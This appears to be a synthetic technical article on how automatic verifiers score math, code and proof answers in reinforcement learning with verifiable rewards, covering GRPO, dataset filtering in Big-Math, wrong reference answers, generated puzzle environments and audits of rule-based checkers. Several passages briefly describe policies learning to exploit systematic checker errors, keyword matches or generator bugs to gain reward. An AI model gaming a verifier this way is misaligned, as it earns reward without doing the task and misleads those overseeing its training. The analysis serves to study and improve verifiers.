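# Verifier coverage in math, code and proof datasets: which answers an automatic checker can and cannot judge

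## What an automatic verifier does and what coverage means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can score. This program, usually called a verifier or checker, gives each of the model's attempts a reward (typically 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected), and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Most of the problems come from mathematics, programming and formal proof, where attempts can be checked against something definite, such as a stored answer or a set of tests.

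The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the same objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the response. A verifiably correct response received a fixed reward, 10 in its runs, and any other response received 0. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems and half instructions with constraints a program can test.

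*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on this kind of training, gives reasons to prefer a program wherever one will do. A program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the model in training can find. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had already reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the work that made the method popular, that they didn't use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen them exploited in large-scale training. But a program can still be consistently wrong, and it can score only what someone has managed to give it as input.

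### From a problem to an update

In each round of training, the training software draws a problem $x$, and the policy (the model being trained) generates $G$ separate responses, called rollouts, $y_1, \dots, y_G$. The rollouts differ because the software samples them at random. The verifier checks each rollout against whatever the dataset stores for that problem, such as a reference answer, and returns a reward $r_i$. An algorithm then uses the $G$ rewards to update the model's weights.

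The most common algorithm for that last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives each rollout a number called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. It is positive when the rollout scored above the group's average. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, with a limit on how much a single step can gain from changing the probabilities. An older algorithm, PPO, got its baseline from a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead,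 so it doesn't need that network.

Suppose the policy writes 16 rollouts and the verifier accepts 4. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the four, that rollout's advantage becomes −0.48, and the update pushes the model away from a correct solution.

When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group contributes no gradient. The standard deviation is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026) puts a small floor under it to avoid dividing by zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model family from the Allen Institute, discards such groups and samples replacements, so that only groups with unequal rewards remain. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, on the grounds that it gives too much weight to problems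 the model almost always solves or almost always fails.

The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, lasted 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. Nobody reads that many responses, so the checker's mistakes affect the model's weights without being reviewed. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

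Several kinds of program can serve as the verifier. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, standardizes the notation and tests whether it equals the reference. The Olmo 3 checker does this with SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A test-based checker runs the submitted program on prepared cases. The reward is either all-or-nothing or the share of tests passed, and the Olmo 3 team tried both. A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by its rules. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses whether Lean accepts the whole proof as one of its rewards. A model judge is a language model that grades the response, with or without a reference answer. DeepSeek-V4's training uses one, guided by written criteria, for tasks that rules and tests cannot judge.

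### Four questions inside one word

If someone reports that a verifier "covers" 95% of a dataset, the figure could mean any of four things, and a verifier can score well on one and terribly on the others.

**Task coverage** is the share of a domain's problems that people can put in a form the verifier can score. *What Broke & Why* counts math, code and retrieval as checkable and open-ended helpfulness as mostly not. Coverage is also incomplete within checkable domains. *Big-Math* (2025), a collection of more than 250,000 math problems, includes only open-ended questions (no multiple choice) with a uniquely verifiable solution and a closed-form answer, meaning one that a finite expression can state. This excludes requests to prove a theorem, which have no such answer.

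A verifier returns no verdict when it crashes, runs out of time or fails to parse a response. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) counts these cases separately from rejections and defines verdict coverage as the number of verdicts, true or false, divided by the number of inputs. One of the four math checkers in the audit returned a verdict on 87.3% of its inputs, and all of those verdicts were correct. The inputs were all rewrites of correct answers, however, so the result doesn't show how the checker treats wrong ones. If crashes were counted as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would have a false-positive rate of zero, even though it had never judged a wrong answer.

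A training run must assign a reward even when the verifier cannot judge a response, because the update needs a number for every rollout. In Tulu 3, a response cut off by the length limit received −10, while a correct answer received +10. Training treats whatever number the designers choose as a judgment of the response.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. Papers often instead report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Recall equals one minus the false-negative rate.

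Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based math checkers had over 99% precision but only 86% recall on average. Almost every response the checkers accepted was correct, but they rejected about one in seven correct responses.

Any such measurement needs a standard of truth, which is usually another imperfect checker. Huang and colleagues used labels from the language model GPT-4o, after finding that it agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has a language model judge short programs, and computes the judge's precision and recall by comparing its verdicts with unit test results. If the judge and the tests both accept a wrong program, these figures count that as a correct verdict.

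**Which parts of the goal does the verdict cover?** DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it. According to *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), a math solution usually counts as correct if its final answer is right, and a program if it passes all its tests, because nobody has a reliable way to assess individual steps. But GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in the rollout. If two arithmetic errors cancel and the final answer is right, the update reinforces the errors along with the rest of the solution.

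Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not an error if the designer wanted only correct answers. The same checker can therefore have error rates of zero when judged on answers and high error rates when judged on reasoning. To check the reasoning, DeepSeek's researchers used a trained model that judges the proof itself in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Lean also checks every step, but it cannot tell whether the formal theorem matches the intended problem.

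A rising reward therefore does not prove progress toward the wider goal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a specification. Over roughly 200,000 verifier calls, the average reward on held-out problems rose to a peak of 0.581, and then training and held-out results diverged. The paper describes the reward as a usable training signal but does not conclude from it alone that the model had become better at verification.

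### A thousand problems

An example with invented numbers shows how the questions interact. A dataset's builders start with 1,000 problems from one domain and can put 600 of them in checkable form, so task coverage is 60%. The policy writes one response to each of the 600, and the verifier returns a verdict on 570, so verdict coverage is 95%. Of those 570 responses, 300 are correct, meaning only that the final answer is right, and 270 are wrong. Both error rates are 10%.

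| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong responses | 27 | 243 | 270 |
| Total | 297 | 273 | 570 |

The observed pass rate is 297 out of 570, or 52.1%, and the true rate is 300 out of 570, or 52.6%. The two rates are close even though 57 verdicts are wrong, because the 27 wrongly accepted answers offset most of the 30 wrongly rejected ones in the average. These errors don't offset each other in training, where each verdict applies to its own rollout.

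The close match is also partly luck. If $p$ is the true pass rate, the observed rate with these errors is

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p$$

which equals $p$ only at one half. A weak policy that gets 10% right would appear to get 18%, and a strong one that gets 90% right would appear to get 82%. The slope of 0.8 is one minus the two error rates, a quantity that researchers call $J$ and that also scales the learning signal when errors are random.

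Precision also changes with the policy. In the table, 270 of the 297 accepted responses are correct, a precision of about 91%. With the same verifier and the same error rates, precision for the weak policy is 50%, because the policy writes few correct responses and many wrong ones, and the verifier accepts equal numbers of each. A precision figure measured on one model's responses may therefore not hold for another model, or for the same model later in training.

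The reported pass rate also depends on the denominator. Counting the 30 missing verdicts as failures lowers it from 52.1% to 49.5%, and dividing by the original 1,000 problems gives 29.7%. Any of these figures is an honest description of the run if the denominator is stated. None of them shows how the policy would do on the 400 excluded problems.

The table also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The 30 rejected correct responses might be scattered at random, or they might all be answers in hours where the reference is in minutes. The false-negative rate is 10% in both cases. Huang and colleagues give "3 hours" against "180 minutes" as an example of the kind of match that rule-based checkers have difficulty recognizing. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the distinction. Errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends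 only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the problem or response, such as a format or a keyword.

If a verifier's errors are random, its false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant throughout training, because the policy can't learn to predict them. If the errors are systematic, the policy can learn the pattern and the rates can change. A policy that loses reward for answering in hours can switch to minutes, which lowers the false-negative rate. If the verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word, the policy can start using that word, which raises the false-positive rate. An audit before training would record the same 10% for either kind of error, but if the error is systematic, that figure may be out of date within a few dozen updates.

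## Which problems are admitted to a checkable dataset

Builders of checkable datasets admit far fewer problems than they collect, and a verifier can score only the ones admitted. *Big-Math* documents this selection in unusual detail. Its builders, from the company SynthLabs and Stanford University, started with 643,374 problems from existing collections. Cleaning each source separately left 463,426, and further filters cut these to 204,112. The builders then added 47,010 multiple-choice questions that they had rewritten as open-ended ones, for a total of 251,122.

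By this count, task coverage is 32% without the rewritten questions and 39% with them. Both figures understate the share of problems a program could grade, because the team also removed duplicates and problems that its models never solved.

### What the filters look for

*Big-Math* requires every problem to have a single correct answer because its team assumed a very simple verifier, one that compares strings. Questions must be open-ended because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question 25 to 50% of the time, and training then rewards whatever reasoning came before the guess. The answer must have a closed form so that the verifier has something to compare. "Uncheckable" here means uncheckable by that simple verifier. The team expects better verifiers to allow multi-part questions and even proofs, although grading a proof in prose is much harder.

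Most of the raw problems came from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems from school exams, competitions and web forums. Its entries have worked solutions but no separate answer field, so the team searched each solution for the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final answer. They dropped every problem whose solution didn't have exactly one box. They also dropped 625 problems (13%) from HARP, a set of US competition problems, because these contained drawing code and the team assumed a model would need to see the picture.

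The team then ran eleven more filters on the remaining problems. To detect most of the unwanted question types, it used both a text-pattern search and a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, prompted with yes-or-no questions such as whether a problem requires a proof. The filters matched 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions with several parts, 40,509 proofs, 5,375 yes/no questions and 949 true/false questions. Another filter matched 27,952 problems that closely resembled others in meaning.

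These counts overlap, since they add up to 279,787 but only 233,907 different problems matched any filter. Some problems that matched were still kept. In MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems, 9,714 matched a filter, but 9,257 are in the final dataset, presumably because removing a duplicate still leaves one copy.

The team made the filters strict on purpose, and they probably rejected thousands of problems with a single checkable answer from Orca-Math, a set of machine-generated word problems for schoolchildren. The pattern search flagged 16,345 of these problems as having several parts, while the language model flagged 2,298. The patterns match any text with items numbered (1) and (2), even if the items are not separate questions.

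### Uneven losses

| Source in Big-Math | Raw problems | Kept as written | Added by rewriting | Final share of raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exams | 276,554 | 63,609 | 35,211 | 36% |
| Orca-Math | 153,314 | 83,215 | 1 | 54% |
| Olympiads | 150,563 | 33,485 | 9,019 | 28% |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 30,192 | 5,740 | 853 | 22% |
| MATH | 12,000 | 9,257 | 48 | 78% |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 7,473 | 3,254 | 0 | 44% |
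| HARP | 4,780 | 2,996 | 0 | 63% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 4,428 | 2,478 | 0 | 56% |
| AMC and AIME competitions | 4,070 | 78 | 1,878 | 48% |
| Total | 643,374 | 204,112 | 47,010 | 39% |

The olympiad collection accounts for 30,357 of the 40,509 proof matches, about three quarters, and most of the yes/no matches. The Chinese school exams account for 83% of the multiple-choice matches. Almost no AMC or AIME problems would have been admitted without rewriting.

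The filters therefore change the mix of mathematics as well as the amount. Orca-Math makes up 24% of the raw problems and 33% of the final dataset, while the olympiad collection falls from 23% to 17%. Training on the final dataset involves proportionally more everyday arithmetic and fewer problems that naturally call for a proof.

### Turning multiple choice into open questions

*Big-Math* used Llama-3.1-405B to rewrite multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. The model extracted the key facts and planned an answer format, wrote the new version, judged whether it had lost or distorted anything, and checked that all the expected pieces were present. For example, one question asked for the sum of the prime factors of 2010 and offered five options. The rewritten version drops the options and asks for a single integer.

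Rewriting does not work for some questions. One asked how two products compare, and the model's rewrite told the solver to answer with >, < or =. The judging step rejected the rewrite because the solver still had only three choices.

The process produced 88,983 rewritten questions that passed the model's own checks. The team then had two Llama models attempt them, and kept only those that at least one model solved and that the smaller model didn't solve every time. This test removed 45% of the questions, either because they were too easy or because neither model reached the stored answer, and left 48,698. The general filters reduced these to 47,010.

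The direct evidence that the multiple-choice format hurts training is thin. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition problems with and without the multiple-choice items. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 15.0% with them and 16.4% without. Almost all of the gain from removing them came from AMC 2023, a benchmark with 40 problems. On a second source, the olympiad collection, the gain was 0.6 points.

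### Where reference answers come from

A boxed answer extracted from a solution is what the solution's writer concluded, and it may be wrong. Checking hundreds of thousands of answers by hand was impractical, so *Big-Math* used models as a rough test. It generated 64 solutions per problem with Llama-3.1-8B and, for a reduced set of problems, five to eight with Llama-3.1-405B. It kept a problem if any of these solutions reached the stored answer. It exempted HARP, Omni-MATH, MATH and GSM8K, which already listed answers separately from solutions.

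The reasoning is that a model is unlikely to arrive at a wrong stored answer by chance. But the test confuses two reasons for failure, since a model may miss the stored answer because the answer is wrong or because the problem is hard. Suppose a model solves a valid problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The problem survives $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

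With 64 attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 47% chance of being kept. For a problem it solves 0.1% of the time, the chance is 6%. The larger model solves some of the problems that would otherwise be dropped, but it gets only a few attempts.

The same formula applies to problems whose stored answer is wrong. If the stored answer comes from a common mistake that the model also makes in 2% of attempts, the problem has a 73% chance of being kept after 64 attempts. Allowing more attempts would keep more hard problems, but also more wrong answers.

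*Big-Math* acknowledges both weaknesses and adds that the models may have memorized some answers from earlier training. It suggests using a stronger, math-specialized model. Such a filter may also discard many hard problems. Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost nothing in the exempted sets, HARP and Omni-MATH, so a test using that model alone would have removed most of both.

Losing these problems doesn't matter when the policy is about as strong as the filtering models, because a problem that the policy never solves gives GRPO no gradient. But builders filter a dataset once, and others then use it to train stronger models. The limit in Big-Math reflects what two models from 2024 could solve, and the problems beyond it are the ones that would be most useful for training a better policy.

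*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the stored answers in *NuminaMath*, which doesn't guarantee that its solutions are correct. It scores candidate solutions with a reward model specialized in mathematics, and if a solution scores above a threshold, its final answer becomes the reference. This reduced 860,000 problems to 452,000. The quality of the references depends on the reward model's accuracy. Problems on which no candidate scores well are dropped, so the selection again favors problems that current models can handle.

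### How often the reference is wrong

Few error rates for math answer keys have been published, and they measure different things. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined DeepScaleR, a widely used set of about 40,000 problems. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model's answers that earlier researchers had labeled incorrect for not matching the reference answers. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct.

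Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and compared the rejected answers with these lists. The reference was incomplete for 9.0% of the problems, typically because it gave only one of several valid answers. They excluded 16.4% of the set because of incomplete references and failures to recognize equivalent answers, which left 12,769 problems.

Those percentages cover only problems on which a model had already disagreed with the key, so they don't describe DeepScaleR as a whole. Working backward gives a starting set of about 15,300 such problems, and 9.0% of that is roughly 1,400, or 3% of DeepScaleR. The true share of incomplete references could be higher, since the other problems didn't go through the check. Incomplete references also fail the first Big-Math requirement, a unique answer, and they make a verifier reject correct responses. A wrong reference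 does that too, and it also makes the verifier accept a wrong response that matches it.

*RREDCoT* (2026) comes closer to giving an error rate for a whole dataset. It reports that manual inspection of a math set of about 7,000 problems, compiled from supposedly curated sources, found "an error rate of 15", presumably 15%. Almost all the questions that looked trivial, were labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution had wrong reference answers. They had seemed difficult because correct responses could not match those answers.

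Human annotation in another domain can be far worse. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and changed 372 of them (62%). One person proposed each correction and a second verified it. Training on the uncorrected examples also reduced accuracy.

The RREDCoT finding matters for anyone who selects problems by difficulty. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong references, and models never match the reference on 45 of those 50 and on 190 of the 950 valid problems. Of the 235 unsolved problems, 19% have wrong references, compared with 5% of the full set and less than 1% of the solved problems. Discarding the unsolved problems, as the Big-Math team did for most of its sources, would remove 45 of the 50 wrong references but also 190 valid, hard problems.

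Other builders instead keep problems that the model never solves. *ReDiPPO* (2026) has the policy attempt each problem eight times before training and discards only those it solves every time. This keeps difficult problems that the policy may be able to solve later in the run. It also keeps problems with wrong reference answers, which tend to be among those never solved. Whether to keep or discard the unsolved problems depends on the accuracy of the original answer key, which few builders have measured.

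### Integer answers and shared sources

Some datasets avoid difficult comparisons by using only integer answers. DAPO-Math-17k, a popular set of about 17,000 problems, has only integer answers because its compilers converted other answers to that form. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) describes a scoring program that extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals the stored integer. The program does not have to check whether two formulas are equivalent.

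Competitions have long converted answers to single integers, too. In one *Big-Math* problem, the natural answer is a fraction, but the required answer is the sum of its numerator and denominator in lowest terms, which is 841. The conversion is easy but loses information, so a wrong fraction whose numerator and denominator also add up to 841 would earn full reward.

A formula can become an integer too. Huang, Liu and colleagues give an example of a game on a row of nine cells in which the solver must find the maximum number of moves. In one version the answer is a formula in $n$:

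$$2\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{n}{i}-1$$

Another version fixes $n$ at 40, and the answer becomes 200,293,447, which is hard to guess. But the solver no longer has to state the general result, and the checker can't verify whether the solver found it.

Keeping only problems with integer answers discards many more problems than converting the other answers does. *ReDiPPO* uses the 40,188 problems in DeepMath-103K that have integer answers, about 39% of the dataset. The excluded problems may be just as well posed.

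For their own dataset, DAPO++, Huang, Liu and colleagues selected new questions by whether a model had learned to solve them. They removed problems from DAPO-Math-17k that also appear in public benchmarks and replaced them with open-ended questions that a model had failed before training on that source and solved afterward. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the result averaged 29.6%, against 29.3% with the plain decontaminated version. This difference is too small to establish that the selection rule helps.

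The same researchers traced 1.45 million problems in math training sets back to 20 original sources. Chinese school exams and olympiad collections supply 44% of them. Much of the rewriting is also inherited. An early dataset, Eurus-2-RL-Data, turned NuminaMath's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which many later sets reused. A wrong reference answer can therefore appear in a dozen datasets that look independent. Huang, Liu and colleagues count it in a dataset's favor if its problems have the same answer wherever they occur, but this check only catches conflicts between answer keys and misses any error that every dataset copied.

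### Problems that a program writes

All of these filters start with problems that people wrote for other purposes. The alternative is to write one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 such pairs, in areas including algebra, geometry, logic, graph problems and games. It includes only tasks whose answers a program can verify without human judgment. Each generator has settings for difficulty, such as the degree of a polynomial, and can produce a practically unlimited number of problems.

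A generator can often produce problems with known answers by starting from the answer. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 of these environments by hand for *RLVE*, which describes the method for Sudoku. The program fills in a complete valid grid and then blanks out some cells. It checks a response by testing whether the grid obeys the rules, which takes almost no computation and doesn't require solving the puzzle. For integrals, the program picks a function, differentiates it and asks the model to integrate the result.

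A verifier that tests answers against a problem's rules removes two of the restrictions that shaped Big-Math. The answer needn't be unique, so a Sudoku with several solutions is acceptable. Difficulty is also no reason to distrust a problem, because the checker's correctness doesn't depend on whether any model has solved it. Zeng and colleagues could therefore raise the difficulty during training each time the policy reached 90% accuracy at the current level.

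Training in the environments produced a reported average gain of 3.37 points over six reasoning benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained extensively. Continuing the model's original training gained 0.49 points with more than three times the compute. In a separate comparison that started from a model without such training, the environments beat DeepMath-103K by about 2 points. Building that dataset had cost roughly $138,000 and used roughly 127,000 GPU hours.

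Writing environments by hand is slow, so *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write both the generator and the checker. The team started with about 100 topic keywords, after removing topics unsuited to rule-based checks, and asked for eight environments per keyword. Of the roughly 800 results, 418 survived filtering. A model judge reviewed the code and the questions, and a statistical test then removed environments where raising the difficulty setting didn't lower the solve rate. This test also discards tasks the model always fails, so it is a form of solve-rate filtering applied to whole families of problems. If a generated checker crashes, the response gets 0, although He and colleagues describe such crashes as negligible after filtering.

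Nearly every generated problem has a verdict, but the verdict can be wrong. *Reasoning Core* (2026) audits the 105 generators in a development snapshot of Reasoning Gym and lists major defects in several. In a task about Conway's Game of Life, the scoring code converts both the response and the reference from text to a truth value. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the answer "False" matches the reference "True". Another generator asks how many rectangles appear in a drawing, but stores the number it drew as the correct answer, even if some can't be made out in the finished picture.

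In the integration task, the algebra library sometimes fails to solve an integral and stores the unevaluated integral as the reference answer. The checker accepts it because differentiating it gives back the original function. A response that only restates the question might pass for the same reason.

Other checkers in the collection are too narrow. *Reasoning Core* identifies a number-grid puzzle whose checker compares each cell with one stored solution, so it rejects other valid grids. A bug in a generator or its checker can affect every problem of that type, whereas a mistake in a human answer key usually affects only one. A policy can also learn to exploit the bug.

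The larger limitation is the choice of problem families. Almost 100% of what a generator produces is checkable, but there is no raw pool to compare it with, like Big-Math's 643,374 problems, so there is no measure of how much of mathematics or reasoning the families represent. Most are puzzles and exercises with a known algorithm. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) points out that most of these environments exist only in English, which narrows the range further.

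Results so far are mixed on whether training on these problems carries over to ordinary mathematics. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on their algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. On MATH, one model's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2% and the other's from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error.

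## How rule-based checkers compare final answers

A rule-based checker uses only text to check whether the final answer in a response means the same as the stored reference. The response may be thousands of words long, and the reference may be written as "1/2", "0.5" or `\frac{1}{2}`, which is a fraction in LaTeX, the usual markup language for formulas. The checker extracts the answer from the response, strips the formatting, parses what remains into a mathematical object and compares that object with the reference.

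Each step can reject a correct answer. These failures all come from real checkers or from examples that their developers and auditors published:

| Step | Reference | Response | Cause of the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 5 | `he has \boxed{5} cars` | The checker looks only for a fixed phrase |
| Normalization | `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}.` | The trailing period |
| Normalization | 6.79 Nm | 6.79 | The missing unit |
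| Parsing | $(-\infty,-14)\cup(-3,\infty)$ | The same intervals | The parser can't read intervals |
| Comparison | 1/2 | 0.5 | The strings differ |
| Comparison | (6,3), (9,3) | (9,3), (6,3) | The solutions are in a different order |
| Comparison | The interval (1,2) | $1<x<2$ | A deliberate rule |

### Finding the answer

The checker in *Entropy Regularization* (2026), written for the MATH competition problems, finds the last `\boxed{}` command in the response and matches the braces so that it extracts a fraction in full. If there is no box, it looks for the phrase "the final answer is". It does not fall back on the last number in the response, because a number in the reasoning can equal the reference by chance. Such matches would also skew comparisons toward models with shorter derivations.

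A strict extraction rule can make a model score far below its ability. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, used to require answers in the form "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company switched to its own open-source checker, Math-Verify, and re-scored all 3,751 submitted models on 1,324 hard problems. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because they usually put their answers in a box, which the old scorer couldn't read.

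*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) separates the effect of extraction from that of comparison. It scores the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, eight for each of 500 MATH problems, in three ways. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model often only boxed its answer, as its earlier training had trained it to do. It then repeats the scoring after training the model further to imitate its own more concise responses.

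| Scorer | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the "Answer:" line, compares strings | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| Also reads boxes, compares strings | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| Math-Verify, compares symbolically | 96.35% | 93.00% |

Before training, reading boxed answers added 59.6 points and symbolic comparison added another 18.2. The second column is more worrying for anyone who uses such scores to judge a training method, because training raised accuracy by 66 points under the first scorer but lowered it by 3 under the third. The trained model wrote plainer answers, which are easier to match by string comparison. It also often ended with only the "Answer:" line, from which Math-Verify couldn't extract words or undelimited sets. A second extraction pass recovered 3.2 points, leaving a decline of less than a point.

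### Cleaning and parsing

Normalization removes marks that carry no mathematical meaning, such as dollar signs and commands that enlarge brackets. *Entropy Regularization* normalizes both answers under two conventions and accepts a match under either.

Units are harder to handle. The documentation of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* gives the example of turning "10 cm" into 10. This helps when a response leaves out the unit, but a checker that simply deletes units treats 10 cm and 10 m as equal, and 3 hours and 180 minutes as different. *AutoVerifier* (2026) is more careful. It accepts 6.79 for a reference of 6.79 Nm only if the question asked for newton meters and the response gives a single final number. Otherwise it abstains.

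Parsing turns the cleaned text into an object that SymPy can manipulate. The leaderboard's old parser could not parse matrices, intervals or percent signs. It also read the equation of a plane, $2x+4y+z-19=0$, as the number 0. A partial parse like this is arguably worse than a failure, because the checker then compares an answer the model never gave.

When parsing fails, the checker in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* returns an error status instead of a verdict of "wrong". This keeps answers it couldn't judge separate from answers it rejected, at least until the training code has to assign a reward.

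### Testing for equality

Checkers usually try the fastest comparison first and stop if the two strings match after normalization. If both sides are numbers, the checker tests whether they agree within a small tolerance, which is how 0.5 can match 1/2. As a last resort, it subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the difference with SymPy. If the result is zero, the answers are equal, so $2\sqrt{2}$ matches $\sqrt{8}$. *Entropy Regularization* stops this last test after five seconds, since a model can write expressions that take extremely long to simplify.

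Symbolic comparison can accept an answer that is algebraically equal to the reference but in the wrong form. It treats $x^2-2x+1$ and $(x-1)^2$ as the same answer, which is fine if the problem calls for any equivalent polynomial. But if the task is to factor $x^2-2x+1$, a response that just copies that expression receives full reward.

By default, Math-Verify rejects the response $1<x<2$ when the reference is the interval (1,2), because a model could otherwise learn to "solve" an inequality by repeating it. It accepts the response (1,2) when the reference is $1<x<2$. The rule rejects some correct answers, but users can switch it off.

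An answer's text doesn't always show whether order matters. For example, "(1,2)" could be a point, an interval or a list of two solutions, and order doesn't matter for the list. The evaluator in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* therefore has an option to compare answers as unordered sets, and whoever configures it decides when to use that option.

Many such choices are hard to see from outside. To compute rewards for MATH problems, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and as plain strings if it isn't. Two people could therefore run the same training script and give different rewards to the same response. UK Government BEIS's *MATH*, part of an evaluation suite, offers three scorers for one benchmark: a grader model, SymPy matching and simple string rules. Its changelog records a correction to the LaTeX normalization in May 2026.

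### An audit with rewritten answers

Measuring how often a checker rejects correct answers normally requires someone to decide which answers are correct. Xin's audit avoids this by taking a reference answer $g$ and applying a rewrite $T$ that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a trailing period. If the checker compares $T(g)$ with $g$ and rejects it, that is a false negative. The audit also applies rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1, and if the checker accepts one of these, that is a false positive.

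Xin tested four checkers on rewritten versions of 4,990 reference answers. Of these answers, 2,990 came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, and Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real ones. The test used 43 rewrites in 14 categories and produced 307,420 verdicts. Two of the checkers were settings of Math-Verify, one reading only LaTeX and the other only plain expressions. The third was a string normalizer descended from the DeepSeekMath code, and the fourth was a cascade that compares answers as exact strings, then as numbers, then with SymPy.

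Xin scored each checker only on the forms within its intended scope:

| Checker | Rewrites in scope | Gave a verdict | Accepted, of all in scope | Accepted, of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

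The paper describes the spread from 53.8% to 95.2% as a comparison on identical inputs, which isn't quite right because the denominators differ. Using all 31,266 rewrites as the denominator for every checker gives about 42% for the plain setting and 87% for the string normalizer, a gap about as wide as the one reported.

The two Math-Verify settings disagree on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. Nearly half of these disagreements involve forms outside the plain setting's scope, such as `\dfrac`, a LaTeX command for a larger fraction. The settings still disagree more than a third of the time on forms within that scope, judging by the category figures. Xin describes the LaTeX setting as the library's default, but Hugging Face says the default uses both extractors together, so the audit may not show what an ordinary user would get.

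Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures. The setting accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects the same fraction when a period or line break follows it. Xin concludes that most of the failures come from untidy strings, which are easy to fix, rather than from LaTeX's difficult grammar.

Part of that 93.0% comes from the design of the test, because half of all the rewrites were in this category. The rejection rates still support the conclusion, since the LaTeX setting rejected 37% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and only about 3% of everything else. Sets had a similar rejection rate, 37.5%, but accounted for only 3.8% of the failures because the test included just 634 of them. They would matter far more in a dataset with many equations that have several solutions. Trailing periods may matter less in training than in the audit, since a checker that extracts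 only the contents of a box leaves out any period after it.

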